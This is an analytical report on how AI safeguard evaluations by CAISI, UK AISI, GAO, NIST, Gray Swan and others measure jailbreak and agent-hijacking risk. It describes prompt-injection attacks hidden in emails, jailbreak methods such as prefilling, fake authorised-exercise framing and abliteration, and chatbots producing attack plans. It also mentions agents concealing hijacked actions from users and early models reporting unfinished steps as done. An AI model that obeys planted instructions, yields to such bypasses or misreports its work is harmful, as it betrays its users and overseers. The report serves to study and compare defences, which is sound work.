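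Filters probably matter a good deal in biology too. CAISI tested the US models with any subject-specific classifiers that their developers had deployed publicly. These filters can block a topic whatever the user's purpose, while GLM-5.2's only safeguard was its training.

### Filtered products against bare weights

In the safeguards tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 with their public filters on, and compared them with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, none of which had such filters.

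The best defence of this arrangement is that it matches what each company released. Organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves have to manage their own access controls, logging and monitoring, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. If CAISI had switched off the American models' filters, it would have tested products that the public can't get, and if it had built filters for GLM-5.2, the result would have depended on its own engineering.

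The arrangement even favoured the Chinese models in one respect, because CAISI left their refusals in place although these can be removed. CAISI therefore described the results as a lower bound.

Many smaller users of GLM-5.2 will reach it through Z.ai's own service or another company's, because the model is far too large for an ordinary computer. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.2 and its successor share a base model with 700 billion parameters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips and tested neither kind of service. If Z.ai filters its service, users there would get fewer harmful answers than CAISI did. The rate CAISI measured could then be too high for them, even though it could be too low for people who download the weights and alter them.

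CAISI was also inconsistent about which deployment of GLM-5.2 it was imitating. It ran a version with reduced-precision parameters because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, but it used the safeguards of a private server.

The objection is stronger for ordinary users than for determined criminals, who can rent suitable chips or look for a hosting company that adds no filters. An evaluation should test the weights alone to judge how much GLM-5.2 might help such criminals.

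They are less useful for judging how well Z.ai trained its model. CAISI doesn't appear to have included an American open-weight model, as it did with gpt-oss in 2025. Such a model would have helped separate the effect of training from that of filters.

CAISI could have separated the effects of training and filters in other ways. It could have put the cyber requests and biology questions to the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from its capability tests, which would have shown how much the American results depended on filters. It could also have tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service to see whether the hosted product added protection. Without these tests, the biology result supports the claim that GLM-5.2 as downloaded answers more sensitive questions than the American services do, but not the claim that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

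### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within a week of its release on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" exploit development or offensive operations. It gives no malicious-request rate or count of messages before a refusal, and mentions no set of malicious requests. The institutes seem to have noticed the lack of refusals while measuring what the model could do. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the results can't show whether the public versions of those models would have refused the same tasks.

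The institutes tested Kimi K3 quickly, before its planned open-weight release, and ran only selected evaluations because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported, so a fuller test of the model's safeguards is now possible.

The published percentages measure capability. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2's 24 percent is higher than the 21.4 percent that CAISI had published for the same model and benchmark earlier that month, and UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the change. Since even a score on a public benchmark can change this much, small differences between rates from private request sets may not be meaningful.

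Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute quotes the assessment's ExploitBench score for comparison, which is about 9.8 out of 16, counting the best of three attempts at each task. That is 61 percent of the maximum, but it measures the model's skill, not its willingness to help, so it can't be compared with DeepSeek's 94 percent.

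*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's updates showed no assessment of a model newer than GLM-5.2.

Commentators have few government figures to quote, so they fall back on old ones. The Just Security article counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models, probably including the one on GLM-5.2, and concludes that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak". Its supporting example is a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious cyber requests make "consistently" too strong, but CAISI showed them as a bar in a chart without a percentage, which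 makes them much harder to quote than the DeepSeek result.

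## British and US tests that report effort or outcomes instead of a percentage

UK AISI also reported percentages at first. It tested five publicly available language models in April 2024 and published the results in May, without naming the models, in what it called its first technical blog post.

UK AISI (2024) scored responses for compliance (whether the model went along with a harmful request), correctness (whether its answer to a question was right) and completion (whether it finished a task such as a coding challenge). For some tasks, the testers gave the model outside tools so that it could run the code it wrote. A language model graded some of the responses, and where necessary the institute compared its grades with human grades on a subset of the items.

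Scoring compliance and completion separately avoids the assumption that a model can do whatever it agrees to do. Relatively simple prompts often overcame the safeguards of the 2024 models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. But those models could not finish long tasks, because they failed to correct their early mistakes and sometimes reported steps as done when they weren't, so a criminal could have got a model to cooperate and still gained little. Models have since improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that by mid-2025 the best models completed software tasks that take a person at least an hour more than 40 percent of the time, up from under 5 percent in late 2023.

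### Why a percentage stops separating models

Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that the 2024 models complied with 8 to 28 percent of a private set of harmful requests without a jailbreak. They complied with 56 to 100 percent after one jailbreak attempt and close to 100 percent after five.

The gap between the most and least compliant models was 20 points without an attack, 44 points with one attempt, and very small with five attempts. A percentage distinguishes models only when the attack works on some of them and not others, as CAISI's did in 2025. Testers who keep improving their attack until it works will report a rate near 100 percent for every model they break, whether it took ten minutes or a month.

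A low attack success rate can also hide that every model tested is vulnerable. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each behaviour came from one successful attempt, about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. Yet all 22 models were vulnerable, and an attacker who can keep trying can tolerate many failures.

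### Measuring the attacker's work

UK AISI's later measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a given model across a range of malicious requests. Universality matters because a serious attacker needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer about a dangerous virus is not much use.

UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and search until they have a jailbreak that gets a high rate of compliance with requests the model was trained to refuse. They decide roughly what malicious-request rate the attack must reach and measure how long it takes to build, whereas CAISI chooses the attack and measures the rate. Laboratories that test burglary-resistant safes similarly rate a safe by the minutes it holds out against skilled people with tools.

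By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Compliance rates under these jailbreaks would have been high for every system.

The institute compared two leading systems, which it did not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its testers wanted answers from both to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The first system took an expert 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long, the figure the institute gave in its summary. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

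### What the 40-fold figure depends on

The 10 minutes and the seven hours were spent on different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. UK AISI's 10 minutes didn't include the work someone else had done to invent the first attack. If the expert had needed 20 minutes to find the public vulnerability, the ratio would have halved, although neither system would have been any more or less secure. The number 40 is therefore a less reliable finding than the fact that the first system fell to a known attack and the second required a new one.

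The times also depend on who is attacking. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one. Experts also differ in skill and luck, so another tester might have broken the second system in three hours or still been trying after twenty. With only one time for each system, readers can't tell how much the times vary. If the same team did both tests, it had six months' more experience by the second, so the safeguards may have improved more than 40-fold.

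The measure also doesn't cover people who reuse a jailbreak someone else invented, which they can copy in minutes once it is shared. A company that hosts its own model can then block the attack, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Seven hours may be enough to stop a curious amateur, but a well-funded group with the right specialist could easily spare the time. UK AISI adds that a model's compliance with a request may not indicate risk, because the information it gives may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to follow.

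Press coverage has overstated the finding. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that testers took 40 times longer to break in "than two years ago". This presents a comparison of two systems, six months apart and on one subject, as an industry-wide trend.

UK AISI describes the progress as uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems. The same model could take much less time to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, and some malicious requests got a direct answer without any jailbreak. Protection varies by subject partly because a company may build a monitoring model to watch for a single kind of misuse, and partly because subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. Open-weight models were jailbroken quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed models.

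More capable models were not reliably harder to break either. UK AISI compared each model's resistance to attacks from a public competition with its score on GPQA, a standard test of capability. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

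In February 2026 the institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to a post on the AISI blog. If software does the searching, hours of expert time measure the effort an attack takes less fully, and testers would also need to report computing costs or the number of requests sent.

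### GAO's covert tests

The main outcome GAO reported is that its investigators got usable attack plans from all four public chatbots they tried. They ran the tests in spring 2026. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it publicly on 18 November.

The investigators used traffic statistics to pick the four most popular platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This is an advantage over tests that companies take part in, because no company could give the investigators special treatment.

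Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. Each also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around this with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". For safety reasons, GAO did not publish the prompts or the key parts of the plans. It also did not say which platform produced which plan.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked GAO's account only after providing the information, and that another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. A malicious-request rate based only on the model's replies would miss both events. Suspending an account after the model has answered may still give the company a chance to alert the police.

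GAO couldn't check the plans by carrying them out, so it worked with experts to decide which parts it could safely validate, and then relied on research, surveillance and interviews. The people it consulted included the commander of a large city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that both types of attack would work. This method is a much better check of content than CAISI's keyword count, which a detailed but useless answer could pass. It is also slow, which helps to explain why GAO has only four results.

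### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, FedScoop reported. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules. GAO's result for Grok may therefore not apply to free accounts, but attackers can buy subscriptions too.

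The companies' most substantial objection, as Raw Story reports it, was that GAO had no control group to show whether someone with a search engine could have found the same material. GAO accepts that the information wasn't new but argues that the platforms turned scattered information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO could have given a second team the same task with only a search engine.

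UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). GAO's tests had no such comparison group, so they do not show how much more dangerous the chatbots made its investigators.

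They do show whether the safeguards stopped people who were clearly seeking an attack plan. The companies train their models to refuse such requests even when the facts can be found in a library, so a control group would not have changed that finding.

### Three hundred prompts, none of them counted as harmful

One company went through more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the agency how its model had responded. About a third of the replies were benign answers, a third were refusals, and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh described this in a GAO video interview and said the company was "almost showing off" its safeguards.

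Taken literally, the three thirds give a malicious-request rate of about zero, even though GAO obtained an attack plan from the platform. The fractions may be rough. If three replies out of 300 contained what the investigators needed, the rate would be 1 percent, and rounding to thirds would hide it. Some of the answers counted as benign may also have looked harmless individually but become harmful when GAO combined them.

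Under either explanation, a persistent user can get everything he wants even when the rate calculated over single prompts is very low. CAISI's single-message requests would not detect this. GAO's tests did, because GAO judged the plan that the investigators had at the end rather than each reply.

### Why four successes give neither a rate nor a ranking

GAO succeeded in four out of four investigations, but that 100 percent isn't comparable to DeepSeek's 94 percent, because CAISI counted responses to single requests and GAO counted whole investigations. On at least one platform, an investigation ran to hundreds of prompts, most of which may have failed without affecting the result.

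The sample is also too small to give a precise rate. Even if the investigations were random draws from one large population, four successes in four tries would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent. GAO tested each platform only once, so its success on any one platform is compatible with almost any rate above 3 percent.

The results can't be used to rank the platforms, because all four had the same result. Suppose GAO had published the names and exact times, and one platform had resisted for eleven hours in the bombing scenario and another for two hours in the grid scenario. The difference might have come from the subject, since companies may guard more closely against questions about explosives. Random assignment stopped GAO from deliberately giving a company an easy or hard scenario, but with two platforms in each group, it couldn't even out the differences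 between the scenarios. To compare the platforms, GAO would have had to run both scenarios on all four, several times each and with different investigators.

GAO's limit of 12 hours is also not comparable with UK AISI's seven hours. UK AISI timed experts building a jailbreak that would work on many biological requests. GAO gave an upper limit on the time needed to produce one plan using common techniques, and warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The two figures therefore don't show that the public chatbots were harder to break than the better-defended system UK AISI tested.

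A single success refutes the claim that a platform's safeguards reliably prevent this kind of misuse. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because it could have meant that the safeguards were good or that the investigators gave up too soon.

### What a buyer, a developer and a legislator can use

Despite their faults, CAISI's percentages are the most useful to a buyer choosing between models, because CAISI names the models. UK AISI says its trends report is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and the two systems behind its best-known result are anonymous, so a hospital can't choose the one that resisted attack for seven hours. It can ask suppliers how long outside experts took to break their systems, and on which subjects. GAO's findings don't help a buyer choose among the four platforms, but they are a good reason to keep its own logs and access controls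 with any of them.

For a developer with strong safeguards, the effort measure is the most useful of the three. If the developer rebuilds its filters and the time needed for a universal jailbreak rises from one hour to six, a test that stops only when the attack works would give nearly the same percentage before and after. Percentages from a fixed set of attacks are still useful because a developer can easily rerun the attacks on every new version to check that old weaknesses haven't come back. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and a developer can use them to trace a successful attack through its own records. The company whose platform locked the account too late would presumably want to do this to learn why its monitoring took so long.

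Legislators have responded most strongly to the demonstration. Senator Hassan, who requested GAO's study, said the public safety threat from AI was "no longer theoretical". She is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and plans to hold at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027. According to Raw Story, her proposals would keep models off the market until their safeguards are adequate, require companies to report illegal activity to the police, and create a standing process for updating protections.

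GAO's four results are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't help Congress decide what "adequate" means. A law requiring safeguards that nobody can break would have blocked every system UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025. Congress could instead set a maximum malicious-request rate, but a developer might meet it by training its model to recognise the jailbreaks in the test. A minimum number of hours that experts must need to break the safeguards would be harder to train for, because the experts can change their methods. The law would have to specify who the experts are, what access they get and which kinds of misuse they must try, since a company could pass on biology and fail within minutes on another kind of misuse.

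## NIST's agent-hijacking experiments: how attack strength and repeated attempts raise the rate

In January 2025, NIST published an experiment in which one AI model seemed fairly secure against a known attack and very insecure against a new one. The experiment measured agent hijacking, so its results are attack success rates, not malicious-request rates. But because the testers changed the attack and kept the same model, the effect of the attack is unusually easy to see.

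### How a hijacking test works

Testers at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, used a public test environment from ETH Zurich. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the environment's four simulated settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data, such as emails or bank statements, and tools an agent can use to read and change the data.

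Each test case combines a user task with an attacker task. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's appointments. The attacker's task is different, such as obtaining a copy of a security code, and the testers hide instructions for it where an outsider could plausibly have put them, such as in an incoming email. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The office setting has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks, which makes 240 test cases, and the four settings together have 629.

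A short program grades each case by inspecting the simulated environment after the agent finishes. If the attacker wanted the security code, the program checks whether an email containing it went to the attacker's address. This avoids the main difficulty in grading a chatbot, which is deciding whether a vague answer counts as help. The attack also can't hijack the program, whereas an AI grader would have to read the planted instructions, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a very good attack might hijack it too.

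Faulty tasks can still make the result wrong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version of the software, fixes bugs in the original tasks and leaves out some low-quality ones. An agent may also follow the planted instructions but fail to complete them. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence rather than security. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to give the agent the attacker's task openly, as if it came from the user, and see whether it can complete it.

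### From 11 to 81 percent

NIST tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and long since superseded. The model was one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of these succeeded against it in 11 percent of cases, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

The institute's staff and testers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks in the office setting and measured success on other tasks that they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases, which can't be explained just by tailoring it to the tasks used in development. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's system.

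The 11 percent figure was an accurate success rate for one attack, and it reflected real progress, since the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been much more vulnerable to the known attacks. But a company that took it as a general measure of security would have expected about one attack in ten to succeed, when a few specialists could write one that succeeded about four times in five.

The testers tailored the attacks behind the 81 percent figure to one model, so it would be unfair to compare that figure with another model's rate under the old attacks. CAISI also doesn't report how long the new attacks took to develop, which matters because an attack that takes an afternoon is a more serious threat than one that takes a month.

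### One average for five attacker tasks

The institute also looked separately at five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
- send a two-factor login code to a stranger
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals, and demand a ransom

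The average success rate was 57 percent, but the rates for individual tasks differed widely. The rate was high for the malicious program and low for the theft of files. The theft involves the most steps, so the agent may have failed at it partly because it made mistakes along the way.

An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. If the testers had added two more harmless emails to the list and the agent had usually sent them, the average would have risen without the agent becoming any more dangerous. CAISI notes that even a low rate for mass theft of files deserves attention because the damage would be great. The malicious program is worrying because it often worked and could give the attacker a way into the user's computer.

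### Twenty-five attempts

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the five tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is:

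1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72 percent. An agent that resists 95 percent of attacks can therefore still be a poor choice for reading email, since an attacker can easily send 25 messages.

The same formula overestimates the success rate in NIST's own experiment. With a 57 percent chance per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts should succeed almost every time, but the measured rate was 80 percent, probably because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose the attack never works in 20 cases out of 100 and has a 71 percent chance per attempt in each of the other 80. The first attempt then succeeds in about 57 cases, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeds in 80.

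The table shows how much this matters when the average chance on the first attempt is 5 percent.

| How the 5 percent arises | Cases broken after 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every case has a 5 percent chance | 72% |
| Half the cases have a 10 percent chance, the rest none | 46% |
| One case in ten has a 50 percent chance, the rest none | 10% |
| One case in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% |

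The success rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to calculate the rate for repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance of success varies between malicious requests and uses this to predict the effect of further attempts. In its model, the share of requests that have not been answered after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where α is small if many requests have almost no chance of being answered. If α is 0.5, going from 25 attempts to 100 halves that share. If every request instead had the same 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, the share would fall from 28 percent to less than 1 percent. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared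 with 12.04 for a simpler method.

They also found that the better of two jailbreaks can depend on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one was less successful than the other on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports two attacks whose ranking reversed when the testers changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

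Real attempts aren't independent either. If a tester sends identical text to a model set to answer as predictably as possible, the second attempt adds almost nothing to the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test with this flaw, in which a hundred supposed attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processed them. But human attackers learn from their failures, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first. The defender can also block the sender or fix the weakness. The 72 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real attack.

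Repetition also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly counts 2 percent of harmless answers as harmful, then after 25 attempts it will have made at least one such mistake on about 40 percent of requests, even if the model never helped. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100 percent of the time when the testers only looked for refusal phrases, but 50 percent when an AI model graded the content. A program that checks whether an email was sent is much less prone to this problem.

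### The Gray Swan competition

The AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to compete at hijacking AI agents, because a few specialists can test only so many ideas. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored the competition, and CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model.

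The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the competition also produced other rates for these two models.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Success of 2,679 selected attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

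The last row comes from a later test in which the organisers reran only attacks that had already worked against at least one model. This selection raised both models' rates about fivefold.

The second row shows that the formula for independent attempts can be far off. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. With a 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts that they would break about 80 percent of the scenarios, but they broke 35 percent. An uneven spread of attempts may explain some of the difference, and some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

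The rates also depend on what counted as an attempt and a success. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final message, which AgentDojo doesn't require. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final message. A program checked the actions, but an AI model scored the messages, so the grading was less certain than AgentDojo's.

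Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked providers to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single step, not as estimates of how often attacks succeed in practice. Without filters, the comparison between models is a fairer test of their training than CAISI's comparisons, which set American services with filters against Chinese models without them.

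The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, transferred best, succeeding between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks that work on weak models may therefore report a misleadingly low rate for a strong model.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a way to keep up with attackers who adapt to each new defence. Gray Swan held further rounds in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

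### HijackEval

CAISI's own test, HijackEval, combines new attacks with 31 public ones, all of which failed against GLM-5.2. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used four attacker tasks and three hiding places for the attack, and chose the best attack on each model for each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place. It made the choice on a separate development set, so an attack that succeeded there by chance gained no advantage in the final results.

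CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. The system tried one candidate attack after another, and CAISI plotted the success rate of the best one found so far. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models, which had their filters on.

The plot shows how often an attack works and how much searching it took to find. The second is similar to UK AISI's measure of effort. A model whose curve stays low for longer is harder to attack, even if all the curves eventually reach the same height. Luck affects the search, so CAISI ran it five times per model and reported the median and the spread. However, the tailored attacks covered only one attacker task and one hiding place, and a model might do worse on others.

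### What an old attack can measure

Testing a model with a fixed, old attack measures only how well it resists that attack, and the same is true of a malicious-request rate measured under a fixed jailbreak. If the rate falls from 40 percent to 5 percent between two versions of a model, the developer has dealt with that jailbreak but may not have done anything about the next one. Dziemian and colleagues mention defences against hijacking and jailbreaks with reported attack success rates of zero that later failed against attacks adapted to them.

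The rise from 11 to 81 percent can't be used to correct other figures. Multiplying the US models' 8 percent under a common jailbreak by seven would be wrong, because a different attack on different models could raise the rate by much more or hardly at all. DeepSeek's 94 percent is easier to interpret, because a model that complies with malicious requests under a common jailbreak is vulnerable however it would respond to a better one. The claim that agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions needs more caution, since NIST didn't describe the attacks in its announcement.

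## One model, several evaluators: how the choice of requests changes the rate

Evaluators can also get different rates from the same model by making different requests. Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 at the end of January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its results. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct malicious request, but jailbroken requests succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3.

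| Model | Evaluator | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cisco | 50 requests from HarmBench, with automated jailbreaking | 100% answered |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Struppek and colleagues | Requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, plain and then jailbroken | None answered, then 98–100% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious cyber requests, plain and then jailbroken | Low percentage in both conditions |
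| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-development tasks | No refusals |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | No refusals |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Simulated attacks, with three ways around the safeguards | 64–100% bypassed |

The evaluators also accessed the models in different ways. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official online interface, so the test included any filters DeepSeek runs there. CAISI ran downloaded copies without filters. Anthropic must have had a downloaded copy too, because one of its methods alters the weights. Cisco doesn't specify how it accessed R1. But differences in access can't explain why CAISI got such different results on two sets of tasks from its own copy of GLM-5.2.

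### HarmBench and DeepSeek R1

HarmBench's 400 behaviours fall into seven categories, which SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Cisco drew 50 behaviours at random, covering six of the seven categories, and used an automated algorithm to search for a jailbreak against R1 for each behaviour. The algorithm found one in all 50 cases.

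The 50 items were harmful requests, and the algorithm supplied the jailbreaks, but Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described the items as common jailbreak prompts. Testing 50 requests shows how many kinds of harm a model can be made to help with, which is closer to what the headline suggested. Trying 50 jailbreaks on one request would instead show how many attacks the model withstands.

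Most headlines compared R1's rate of 100 percent (50 of 50 requests) with 26 percent (13 of 50) for OpenAI's o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports a rate of 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same test, and Futurism reports 96 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama therefore resisted only two more requests than R1. Another random draw of requests could easily have removed that difference, so Cisco's test is poor evidence that R1 was weaker than every American model, although it is good evidence that R1 was much weaker than o1-preview.

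When all 50 randomly drawn requests succeed, the true rate over the whole list is very likely above 93 percent. That conclusion applies only to HarmBench. Random sampling doesn't make HarmBench resemble the requests criminals actually send, and the same model might have a lower rate on another list. Testing all 400 behaviours would not have solved this problem, though Cisco could presumably have afforded to do so, since its assessment cost less than $50.

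*Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2025) also uses HarmBench, but reports results for 510 behaviours. HarmBench has 400 text requests and 110 that involve an image, so two tests "on HarmBench" may not use the same requests. The paper compares DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under seven attacks. DeepSeek's models resisted some automated attacks comparatively well but failed more often against prompts written by people. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent.

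TAP-T, one of the attacks that DeepSeek's models resisted, derives from earlier work by the researchers behind Cisco's test. Their newer algorithm beat R1 every time. So two teams used the same public collection and related attacks, but one described DeepSeek as failing completely and the other as selectively robust. Wu and colleagues attribute the selective robustness to DeepSeek's architecture, in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. This explanation is speculative, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design and the two companies also trained their models differently.

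### GLM-5.2: few answers, but no refusals

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while CAISI found that it refused most malicious cyber requests. The results probably differ because SaferAI was measuring how well the model could perform its tasks, and testers seldom add a criminal motive to tasks of that kind. CAISI's exploit tasks didn't state a criminal motive either, and GLM-5.2 attempted all of them.

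UK AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open-weight models' cyber capabilities, though DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused. But in FAR.AI's tests, V4 Pro blocked every direct request. Someone who had read only about those direct requests would expect a very cautious model.

The mix of tasks could change GLM-5.2's rate substantially even if the model behaved the same way. Suppose the model complied with 3 of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, or 10 percent. If CAISI had added its ten exploit tasks to the same list and counted each attempt as compliance, the rate would have been 13 of 40, or about 33 percent. With 30 exploit tasks, it would have been 33 of 60, or 55 percent. Separate rates for the two kinds of task are more informative than a combined rate.

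### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's test

Anthropic's range of 64 to 100 percent for GLM-5.3 covers three methods of attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that telling the model it was taking part in an authorised exercise worked 64 percent of the time. Prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's reasoning, worked 92 percent of the time, and abliteration worked every time.

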